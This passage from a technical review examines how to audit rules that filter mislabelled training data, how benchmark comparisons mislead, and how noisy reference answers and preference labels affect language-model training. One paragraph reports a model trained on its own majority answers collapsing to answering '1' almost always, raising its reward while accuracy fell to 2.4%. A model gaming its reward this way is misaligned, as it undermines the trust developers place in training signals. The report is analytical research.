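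The planted labels must be changed back to their original values before the final training. If the audit leads to a change in the rule, the next audit needs a new hand-checked sample, because the old one influenced the rule.

### A worked audit

Suppose a rule keeps 30,000 of 50,000 images, and a reviewer relabels 400 kept and 400 rejected ones.

| Group | Images | Wrong labels in the sample | Estimated wrong labels | Estimated clean labels |
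|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 30,000 | 32 of 400 (8%) | 2,400 | 27,600 |
| Rejected | 20,000 | 260 of 400 (65%) | 13,000 | 7,000 |

The estimated precision is 92%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p estimated from n examples, or 1.36 points here.

The estimated recall is 27,600/34,600 = 79.8%. It depends on both samples. If A and B are the estimated numbers of clean images in the kept and rejected groups, with standard errors s_A = 407 and s_B = 477, the standard error of the recall is approximately

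√(B²s_A² + A²s_B²)/(A + B)²,

which gives a margin of 2.2 points.

About 30.8% (±2.5 points) of the labels are wrong, so keeping 30,000 images at random would give 69% precision. The selection is far better than chance, and it rejects 84% (±4.5 points) of the wrong labels. The audit also shows that the keep rate is too low for full recall. There are about 34,600 clean images, so even a perfect ranking that kept 30,000 could not exceed 87% recall.

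Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 3% of correct labels, about 11 of the 32 reported errors in the kept sample are false alarms, and the true precision is nearer 95%. It helps to have two people label each image without seeing its given label or its group, and a third settle their disagreements.

### Why planted errors flatter a method

Suppose we also plant 1,000 random errors in this dataset and the rule rejects 960 of them. That is 96%, compared with 84% of the errors that were already there. The true rejection rate for random errors may be even higher, because some of the planted labels are correct. If an image was already mislabelled, replacing its label with one picked at random from the other nine classes has a one in nine chance of restoring the true label. This would happen for about 34 of the 1,000 planted labels, and a perfect rule would keep them.

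Random errors are easier to catch than human errors, which often follow a pattern. Yuan and colleagues, who proposed Early Cutting, kept 60% of CIFAR-10 by learning time at 40% noise. Wrong labels made up 4.57% of the kept set under symmetric noise and 12.52% under instance-dependent noise. The rule let through about 7% of the symmetric errors and 19% of the instance-dependent ones.

For a harder test, we can plant plausible errors by taking examples whose labels a reviewer has confirmed and replacing each label with the class that the network ranks second. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) instead creates label errors from the ambiguity of images degraded by several kinds and levels of corruption. To check how realistic the errors are, it compares the resulting label distributions with CIFAR-10H, which records how human annotators divided over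 CIFAR-10 images. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If people split 70/30 between "cat" and "dog" and the artificial labels split 50/50, the distance is 0.2.

Planted errors also can't show how many clean examples a rule throws away. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, planted symmetric errors in several image datasets. Their detector combines the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label with the image's distance from the nearest cluster centre. The table gives results for one network. The last column is calculated from the other two and the noise rate.

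| Dataset and planted noise | Planted errors caught | Share of removed images that were planted errors | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.84% | 46.10% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 94.91% | 95.82% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 5% | 99.37% | 20.31% | 20.5% |
| ImageNet-100, 40% | 98.11% | 95.75% | 2.9% |

On ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) with 5% noise, the detector caught nearly every planted error, but four of every five images it removed were clean. The result would have looked excellent if judged only by the share of planted errors caught.

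Detectors are easier to compare when they all flag the same number of examples. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) had each method flag as many examples as there were label errors. The share of flagged examples that are mislabeled then equals the share of errors caught, so one number measures both. In most tests, on image and tabular data with synthetic and real noise, the best method used predictions on the training examples themselves, averaged the probabilities, and scored each label by its logit margin, which is the raw score of the given label minus the highest raw score of any other class. The benchmark tests only how well methods rank examples, because a user would not know how many to flag.

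### Retention by class and change between epochs

A low keep rate for one label can mean that many of its labels are wrong or that the rule is discarding clean examples. Checking that label's rejected examples by hand shows which. In the skin-image experiment by Ma and colleagues, where Co-teaching lost two classes completely, this check would have revealed the problem.

A sample of 400 is small once it is divided among classes. With 40 kept images per class, finding no errors in a class is still compatible with an error rate of about 7%, because a class with that rate would show no errors about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a class with only 70 images, it makes sense to check them all. If rare classes make up a larger share of the sample than of the dataset, the overall estimate has to weight each class by its true size.

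The change in selection between two epochs can be measured by their overlap, which is the number of examples kept at both epochs divided by the number kept at one or both. If two epochs each keep 30,000 of 50,000 images and share 27,000, the overlap is 27,000/33,000 = 0.82. Two random sets of that size would share about 18,000 images, for an overlap of 0.43. A low overlap means the selection depends heavily on the choice of epoch, which is a reason to use a longer history.

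The overlap can be high even when labels are wrong. With the agreement criterion, it reaches 1 once the network has memorised all its labels, including the wrong ones. Comparing runs with different seeds can expose chance selections that were made early in one run and then reinforced, but mislabelled easy examples will tend to be selected in every run.

### Why random removal is the right baseline

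Selection changes both the amount of data and its quality. Suppose a network trained on the kept set beats one trained after removing as many examples at random, but loses to one trained on everything. Then the rule does find wrong labels, but losing so many clean examples hurts the network more than removing the wrong labels helps it. If the network doesn't beat the one trained after random removal either, the selection has achieved nothing useful.

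Fang and colleagues retrained networks on the cleaned data and compared them with networks trained on the uncleaned data and on data cleaned by Cleanlab, a widely used tool based on confident learning. Accuracy fell in several settings with little noise. They suggest that their detector removed informative hard examples or left a less representative set. They didn't include random removal as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from having less data and how much from losing those particular images.

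The networks trained on all the data, on the selected examples and on a random subset of the same size should get the same number of updates. With batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates on 50,000 images but only 235 on 30,000, so training for equal numbers of epochs would give the network on all the data more updates. A second random baseline, which removes as many examples of each given label as the selection did, separates the effect of changed class sizes from the effect of which examples were chosen. Measuring small differences in accuracy takes several seeds and a large test set. On 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 85% has a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points.

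### Benchmarks with human errors

CIFAR-N consists of the CIFAR training images relabeled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers can measure precision and recall by treating the original labels as the true ones. Each CIFAR-10 image has labels from three workers. The label sets Random 1, 2 and 3 each use one of these labels per image, while Worst uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one. Worst therefore contains real human mistakes, but more of them than a single worker would make.

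Yuan and colleagues re-ran several methods on CIFAR-N in 2025. In the table, RLM is a 2024 selection method that uses a more robust estimate of each example's loss. The last column gives the same methods' results on synthetic noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | CIFAR-10N, Worst | CIFAR-100N | CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.16% | 80.00% | 54.53% | 51.58% |
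| Late Stopping | 89.71% | 86.10% | 57.32% | 61.71% |
| RLM | 92.21% | 86.25% | 57.90% | 67.31% |
| Early Cutting | 92.50% | 87.43% | 66.52% | 69.94% |

On CIFAR-100, plain training does slightly better with the human labels than with the synthetic ones, but selection helps less. Late Stopping gains 10 points over plain training on synthetic noise and 3 on human errors. RLM gains 16 and 3 points, and Early Cutting gains 18 and 12. So results on synthetic noise can overstate how well a method handles human errors, even when the noise is instance-dependent, which is meant to be realistic. Early Cutting has a large lead on CIFAR-100N, but the lead comes from the full system, not selection alone. On Random 1, Early Cutting's lead over RLM is smaller than RLM's standard deviation over three runs.

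Papers usually report only test accuracy on WebVision and Clothing1M, because most training images in these two datasets have no verified label. WebVision has 2.4 million images, collected from Google and Flickr by searching for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. About 20% of the labels are wrong, and some images belong to none of the classes. Most papers train on only the Google images for the first 50 classes, about 66,000 images, and test on the validation images of both WebVision and ImageNet. Clothing1M contains clothing pictures from shopping sites, in 14 classes.

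Sun and colleagues (2026) report that their method reached 82.60% accuracy on the WebVision validation images, against 77.32% for DivideMix and 63.58% for Co-teaching with the same type of network. However, they took the competitors' figures from earlier papers, and training set-ups differ a lot between papers. For example, plain training reached 58.24% in Gui and colleagues' table and 67.32% in that of Yuan and colleagues, who used a different network and schedule. Plain training in Yuan and colleagues' set-up therefore scored higher than Gui and colleagues' complete method, which reached 66.56%.

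Accuracies on Clothing1M are also hard to compare across papers. Wei and colleagues report 64.54% for plain training, 68.51% for Co-teaching and 74.16% for Self-Filtering, their method based on fluctuation events. But plain training reached 68.8% in Patel and Sastry's experiments, slightly above Wei and colleagues' figure for Co-teaching. The gain over plain training within one paper is therefore more informative than the accuracy. Differences among the top methods are also very small. When Self-Filtering used the rejected images as unlabelled data, it reached 75.08%, 0.32 points above DivideMix.

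### Best epoch and last epoch

A reported accuracy also depends on which epoch it comes from. For CIFAR-10 with 40% pairwise noise, Gui and colleagues give two figures for each method, one from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy and one from the last epoch.

| Method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83.20% | 56.12% |
| Co-teaching | 78.18% | 71.76% |
| JoCoR | 83.48% | 83.42% |
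| Mean loss, ranked within each label | 86.73% | 86.57% |

Co-teaching is five points worse than plain training at the best epoch, but almost 16 points better at the last epoch. The last epoch is what someone gets by training for a fixed time and never checking, while the best epoch is possible only for someone who can tell when to stop. Almost any method can look good when a paper compares its best epoch with a competitor's last epoch.

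"Best" can also mean the highest test accuracy at any epoch, which is too optimistic because it uses the test labels to pick the network. Ma and colleagues report this figure along with two others, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs and the test accuracy at the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels. The last of these is closest to what a user with only noisy labels could achieve by choosing an epoch. An average over the last epochs is also realistic if the length of training was fixed in advance.

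### When re-runs disagree

Self-Filtering reached 89.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise in its own paper, and 86.93% when Yuan and colleagues re-ran it. The table also includes Me-Momentum, another method that tries to keep hard clean examples. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs in the first column and three in the second.

| Method | Wei and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
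|---|---|---|
| Self-Filtering | 89.97% ± 0.49 | 86.93% ± 0.14 |
| Me-Momentum | 86.66% ± 0.91 | 88.80% ± 0.29 |

Self-Filtering wins by three points in its own paper but loses by two in the re-run. Variation between seeds is too small to explain this difference. Both papers used an 18-layer network, but Wei and colleagues trained for 75 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.02, while Yuan and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs with a starting rate of 0.1. With 40% symmetric noise, however, Self-Filtering scored higher in the re-run (90.46%) than in the original paper (89.54%).

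Uneven tuning is a likely cause of such reversals. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that papers commonly train every method with the same learning rate, so it is unclear whether a competing method would have done better with a different one. The choice matters, since the best rate found for plain training in that paper was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The paper gave every method the same search budget, which is fairer than using one setting for all.

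Some comparisons also give the methods information that a user would not have. Gui and colleagues assume that the noise rates are known, as do the Co-teaching and JoCoR papers. In the worked audit above, checking 800 labels by hand estimated the noise rate only to within 2.5 percentage points, so a fair test would give the methods an estimate with an error of that size. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) objects that many experiments on CIFAR-10 tune their settings on 10,000 clean images, although the methods are meant for people without many clean labels.

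### Validation on noisy labels

The same paper argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. The case is easiest to see for symmetric noise. Suppose a network's true accuracy is a, the noise rate is τ, and there are c classes. The network matches a noisy label if both are right or if both pick the same wrong class, so its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

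a(1 − τ) + (1 − a)τ/(c − 1).

This score rises with a as long as τ is below (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes, so with enough validation data the better network scores higher. But the difference between two networks' scores shrinks to 1 − τc/(c − 1) times their difference in a. With ten classes, that factor is 0.56 at 40% noise and 0.11 at 80%.

Suppose two networks have true accuracies of 70% and 75%, and the validation set has 5,000 images with noisy labels, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with SELF. At 40% noise, the networks' expected scores differ by 2.8 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7. At 80% noise, the difference is 0.56 points and the standard error is 0.53, so the worse network will often score higher. On 1,000 images with clean labels, the difference is 5 points and the standard error is about 1.4. Getting the same ratio of difference to standard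 error at 80% noise would take about 54,000 noisy labels, more than the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

SELF uses validation accuracy to decide when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with noisy validation labels and with 1,000 clean images.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, noisy validation | CIFAR-10, clean validation | CIFAR-100, noisy validation | CIFAR-100, clean validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93.70% | 95.10% | 71.98% | 74.76% |
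| 60% | 93.15% | 93.77% | 66.21% | 68.35% |
| 80% | 69.91% | 79.93% | 42.09% | 46.43% |

The ten-point gain on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise fits the calculation, and Nguyen and colleagues also blame the very noisy validation set for most of the gap. The calculation doesn't explain the 1.4-point gain at 40% noise, where 5,000 noisy labels should separate two networks at least as well as 1,000 clean ones.

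*crowd-hpo* (2025), which studies datasets labelled by several workers, found that tuning on clean validation data greatly improved on default settings and changed the ranking of the methods. Tuning with selection criteria designed for noisy validation labels also improved strongly on the defaults, so tuning is worthwhile even without clean validation data.

When some classes are noisier than others, validation on noisy labels can rank networks wrongly, however many labels are used. Suppose annotators never mislabel frogs but call 40% of cats dogs. Each time a network misclassifies a frog, it loses one match with the given labels. Each time it calls a cat a dog, it loses a match with probability 0.6 and gains one with probability 0.4, so it loses 0.2 matches on average. A network with 400 such cat errors therefore loses 80 matches on average, while one with 100 frog errors loses 100, so the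 first network tends to score higher despite making four times as many mistakes. A perfect network would still score highest, as Gui and colleagues prove for noise in which the true class is always the most common label, but in practice the networks being compared are imperfect.

With instance-dependent noise, a worse network can score higher than a perfect one on noisy validation labels. Suppose 10% of the images show the kind of cat from the earlier example, which annotators label "dog" 70% of the time, and all other labels are right. A perfect network matches 93% of the validation labels. A network that calls all these cats dogs but is right about everything else matches 97%, although its true accuracy is 90%. A larger noisy validation set would make choosing the wrong network more likely, but a hand-checked sample would reveal the mistake.

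## Selecting training answers for language models

Language models also train on answers that may be wrong, but the selection rules for classifiers don't carry over directly because a language model writes its answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers each question several times, and a program compares every final answer with a reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The reference answer serves as the given label, and it can be wrong.

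GRPO, a common training algorithm, converts these rewards into advantages. From each sample's reward, it subtracts the mean reward of all the samples for the same question, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the right answer is 12, and the model answers 12 in five of eight samples, 15 in two and 9 in one. The table shows the advantages for three possible reference answers.

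| Reference answer | Samples answering 12 | Samples answering 15 | Sample answering 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong reference answer teaches the model a mistake only if one of the model's sampled answers matches it. For example, if some samples give 15 but none give 40, a wrong reference answer of 15 reinforces the mistake, while 40 has no effect. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the first kind of wrong label active and the second inactive. In a classifier, by contrast, every wrong label contributes to the loss.

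The same label can be active in one epoch and inactive in the next. A wrong answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of eight samples.

### Early progress on mislabelled questions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion weights, on 800 maths questions with eight sampled answers per question. To create inactive noise, they replaced reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced them with wrong answers from the model's current samples. These labels can change during training, unlike the fixed wrong answers in a real dataset.

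In experiments with half of the labels wrong, the model's prediction for each question was the most common of its sampled answers. Early in training, the accuracy of these predictions rose at a similar rate on clean and mislabelled questions. It passed 60% in both groups under active noise and 70% under inactive noise. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind.

As with image classifiers, what the model learns from clean examples also helps with mislabelled ones. In the theorem that Yang and colleagues derive, the right answer gains on an active wrong one if

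γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n,

where ρ is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how much progress on clean questions helps with mislabelled ones. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the condition holds when fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The theorem also assumes that the model initially finds the right answer more likely than the wrong one, which excludes questions on which the model already prefers the mistake.

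### Online Label Refinement

Online Label Refinement, the method Yang and colleagues propose, replaces suspicious reference answers instead of removing questions. It works as follows:

1. In each epoch, record the majority answer to every question and the share of samples that gave it.
2. Train on the original reference answers for the first five epochs.
3. After that, fit a straight line to the recorded shares. The slope must exceed 0.05 per epoch.
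4. Find the answer that has been the majority answer in the most epochs. It must match the current majority answer.
5. If both tests pass, use the majority answer as the reference for this epoch. Otherwise, use the original one.

Suppose the majority answer is 12 in each of six epochs, and its share is 3/8, 3/8, 4/8, 5/8, 5/8 and 6/8. The slope of the share is 0.079 per epoch, so 12 replaces the original reference answer. The method already has the samples it needs, so the extra computation is negligible.

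The slope test can undo a correction. If the share in this example stays at 6/8, the slope drops below 0.05 in the tenth epoch and, by the published rule, the original wrong answer returns. With eight samples per question, no record can pass the slope test after 26 epochs. A question that the model answers correctly in six of eight samples from the start never passes it. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, a software framework that keeps accepted corrections by writing them into the dataset between training rounds.

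The agreement rules described earlier compare each prediction with the given label. The history test in Online Label Refinement instead compares the majority answer only with earlier majority answers, so the given label does not affect the decision to replace it. If the majority answer matches the given label, the replacement changes nothing.

Taking eight samples in one epoch also can't replace a history across epochs. More samples give a better estimate of what the current model prefers, but they all come from the same weights, so they can't show whether that preference will last. However, many training runs are short, so a history may not be available. Two of the studies discussed below train for only two or three epochs.

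### Results and the value of the history test

The next table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, ordinary training | Inactive, with refinement | Active, ordinary training | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
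| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in every row. In ordinary training, active noise was clearly worse than inactive noise when 10% or 90% of the labels were wrong. At the noise levels in between, the difference was under two points, so wasted questions can hurt training nearly as much as misleading ones.

Yang and colleagues also removed each test in turn and compared other methods, with half the labels wrong.

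| Method | Inactive noise | Active noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| Random selection of questions | 38.0% | 34.8% |
| Small-loss selection | 36.6% | 18.1% |
| Refinement without the slope test | 38.3% | 37.0% |
| Refinement without the history test | 36.9% | 37.2% |
| Full refinement | 44.9% | 41.9% |

Leaving out the history test lowered performance by 8.0 points under inactive noise and 4.7 under active noise. It also reduced the accuracy of the selected majority answers by about 20%, from nearly 100%. This is the most direct evidence that a history helps in this setting.

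However, the results depend heavily on the settings. With a slope threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.05, accuracy was 40.2% under inactive noise and 35.4% under active noise, so the gain under active noise disappeared. A threshold of 0.075 gave 39.4% and 36.8%. Small changes to the threshold therefore lowered accuracy about as much as removing a test did. The tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs. Gains were also much smaller on a model with eight billion weights, at 0.3 points under inactive noise and 1.2 under active noise, compared with 5.6 and 3.6 points on the four-billion-weight model with 4,000 questions.

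Small-loss selection did very badly under active noise because a low loss means something different in GRPO than in a classifier. When all the samples for a question match the reference answer, or none do, every advantage is zero and so is the loss. Yang and colleagues point out that a low loss therefore often means the model can learn nothing from the question. This explains why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell below that of the untrained model. The share of samples that match the reference answer would be a closer equivalent of the classifier's loss.

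### Does noise slow learning or damage it?

Researchers disagree about how much wrong answers harm this kind of training. Some earlier experiments suggested that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the dataset behind one such result and found that 8 of 20 randomly chosen "wrong" answers were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format.

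They then rechecked the whole dataset with a stronger model, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it. The remaining 12,769 questions all had wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. After three epochs, accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with right answers, depending on the benchmark. Training with the wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model for putting its final answer in the required format.

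The drop in accuracy grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, failed to recover the lost accuracy when half were wrong.

Zhu and Kang found the same problem with human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion weights were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

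Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for a different kind of noise. They assume a checker that makes random mistakes. Let J be the share of right answers it rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplest model it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

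where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so it alone decides the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and noise only slows the process. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The table shows the share of validation problems the model solved on its first attempt after two epochs of training. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

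| J | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction changes near J = 0, as predicted. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. After two epochs, noise had lowered accuracy here too.

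### Random flips and fixed wrong answers

A wrong reference answer, unlike a random flip, rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it and never rewards the right answer. In the example at the start of this section, a reference answer of 15 rewards none of the right samples and two of the three wrong ones, so J for that question is −0.67. J is zero for the inactive answer, 40. Rad and colleagues' reasoning implies that training on the first question alone would make the model worse, even if the dataset's average J is positive.

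Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the other questions help. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch matter far more, so a wrong label does lasting damage mainly when it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times one error if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

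To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and changed the rewards in two ways. They flipped some at random, and flipped about the same number by a rule based on length, which punished the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the one from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and a negative one means that the update points away from the correct one. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

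| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips make the average update smaller but don't change its direction. If the flip rate is ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. J is also 1 − 2ε in this case, so both analyses imply that random noise slows learning.

The type of noise therefore explains much of the dispute. Rad and colleagues studied random flips. Zhu and Kang instead used fixed wrong answers that the model already tended to give, so during training it earned 149% more reward on them than on right answers. Human errors in database queries may also follow shared patterns, though Zhu and Kang did not measure this.

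Another difference is that Wilson and colleagues compared single updates, while Zhu and Kang measured accuracy after several passes over the same questions, which gives small shared errors time to build up. When every label is wrong, there are also no clean questions to outweigh the errors. Zhu and Kang stopped after three epochs because they saw no further improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their noise only slowed learning. A decisive test would train one model to convergence on the same questions with each type of noise.

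### Using the majority answer as the reward

A model might learn from its own majority answers, without reference answers, if its errors on different questions cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that, for all five models they tested, the update from majority answers pointed in almost the same direction as the update from true answers. The majority's errors had little in common across questions.

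True answers still produced a better model than majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with rewards based on each, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by taking the majority answer from 64 samples per problem. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-answer rewards and to 84.5% with true-answer rewards. Over the nine steps they examined, the errors in successive updates had a small component in a common direction, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

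Longer training can make a model's errors much more alike. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on its own majority answers until it answered "1" to almost every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

An answer that spreads like this makes up a growing share of the model's answers and stays consistent with its earlier ones, so it could pass both tests in Online Label Refinement. Training on the given labels for the first epochs may prevent such a collapse, but the tests can't detect one. They also miss any other mistake the model learns early and keeps, like the mislabelled easy examples in image data.

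### Filtering preference comparisons

Language models also train on human preferences. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and a label error means that the two responses are the wrong way round. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs with the loss

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))]),

where a is the preferred response, b is the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities from the current and starting models, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant. The loss starts at ln 2. It falls below that once the model has shifted towards the preferred response, so a threshold of ln 2 works like the agreement criterion with two classes.

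Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, select preference pairs by their loss on models that have not trained on them. They split the data in half at random, train one model on each half, and score each pair with the model trained on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. On one standard dataset, they keep the half with the lowest average loss and train on it from easy to hard. This raised win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test prompts. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they chose the fraction of pairs to keep using results on the same prompts.

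Gao and colleagues argue that the rejected pairs are mostly too hard for the model rather than mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. But reversing every label in a group helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong before, 70% would be wrong afterwards. The test also used a small, high-quality dataset, where few errors were likely. Filtering helped more on their other dataset, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs.

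Their experiment with model size is better evidence that difficulty matters. On the high-quality dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with three billion weights to 81% for one with 14 billion. If the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, a larger model should not benefit from more of them.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes two other methods for handling noisy preferences. ROPO alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering. PerpCorrect finds and corrects reversed pairs by comparing the perplexity of the two responses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for text the model predicts well. The paper proposes learning a weight for each pair instead.

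Preference labels have only two classes, so methods based on a transition matrix are usable again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flipped some training labels and tested one such method on reward models, which learn to score responses. On one dataset, the method reduced mean squared error only from 0.120 to 0.117.

Examples with the lowest loss aren't always the most useful. *P²-DPO* (2026) measures how strongly the starting model already favours the preferred response in each pair. It keeps the middle 95% of pairs and drops those with very large margins in either direction as less effective for training.

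### Filtering fine-tuning data

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses word by word. Studies disagree on whether to choose examples that the model already predicts well.

| Work | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| *Data Whisperer* | a selected 1% with lower perplexity than the full data |
| *MM-GEN* | the middle half by perplexity |
| *Low-Confidence Gold* | examples on which a small classifier has low confidence |
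| *UserGPT Technical Report* | questions where a model's answer differs from the label |

The amount of data explains part of this disagreement. *Data Whisperer* (2025) found lower perplexity in its selected examples on three tasks and suggests that easy examples help most when there are few of them. *MM-GEN* (2025) filters examples generated by a stronger model. It discards those with low perplexity because the model being trained already fits them, and those with high perplexity because they may be incomplete or wrong. *Low-Confidence Gold* (2025) looks for challenging examples so that it can train on less data.

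The *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) applies the agreement criterion in reverse. It discards questions where a model already gives the recorded label, because training on them would change the model little. This cuts a million questions to 490,000. The filtering is risky because the labels come from older heuristic rules. If 10% of the original labels were wrong and the model agreed with none of the wrong ones, about 20% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

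Selection can also work on parts of a response. *Token Cleaning* (2025) treats uninformative tokens as label noise and scores each token by the difference in its loss between a base model and a reference model. A token that both models predict easily has a low loss but also a small difference, so the score separates tokens a model already predicts well from those it can still learn.
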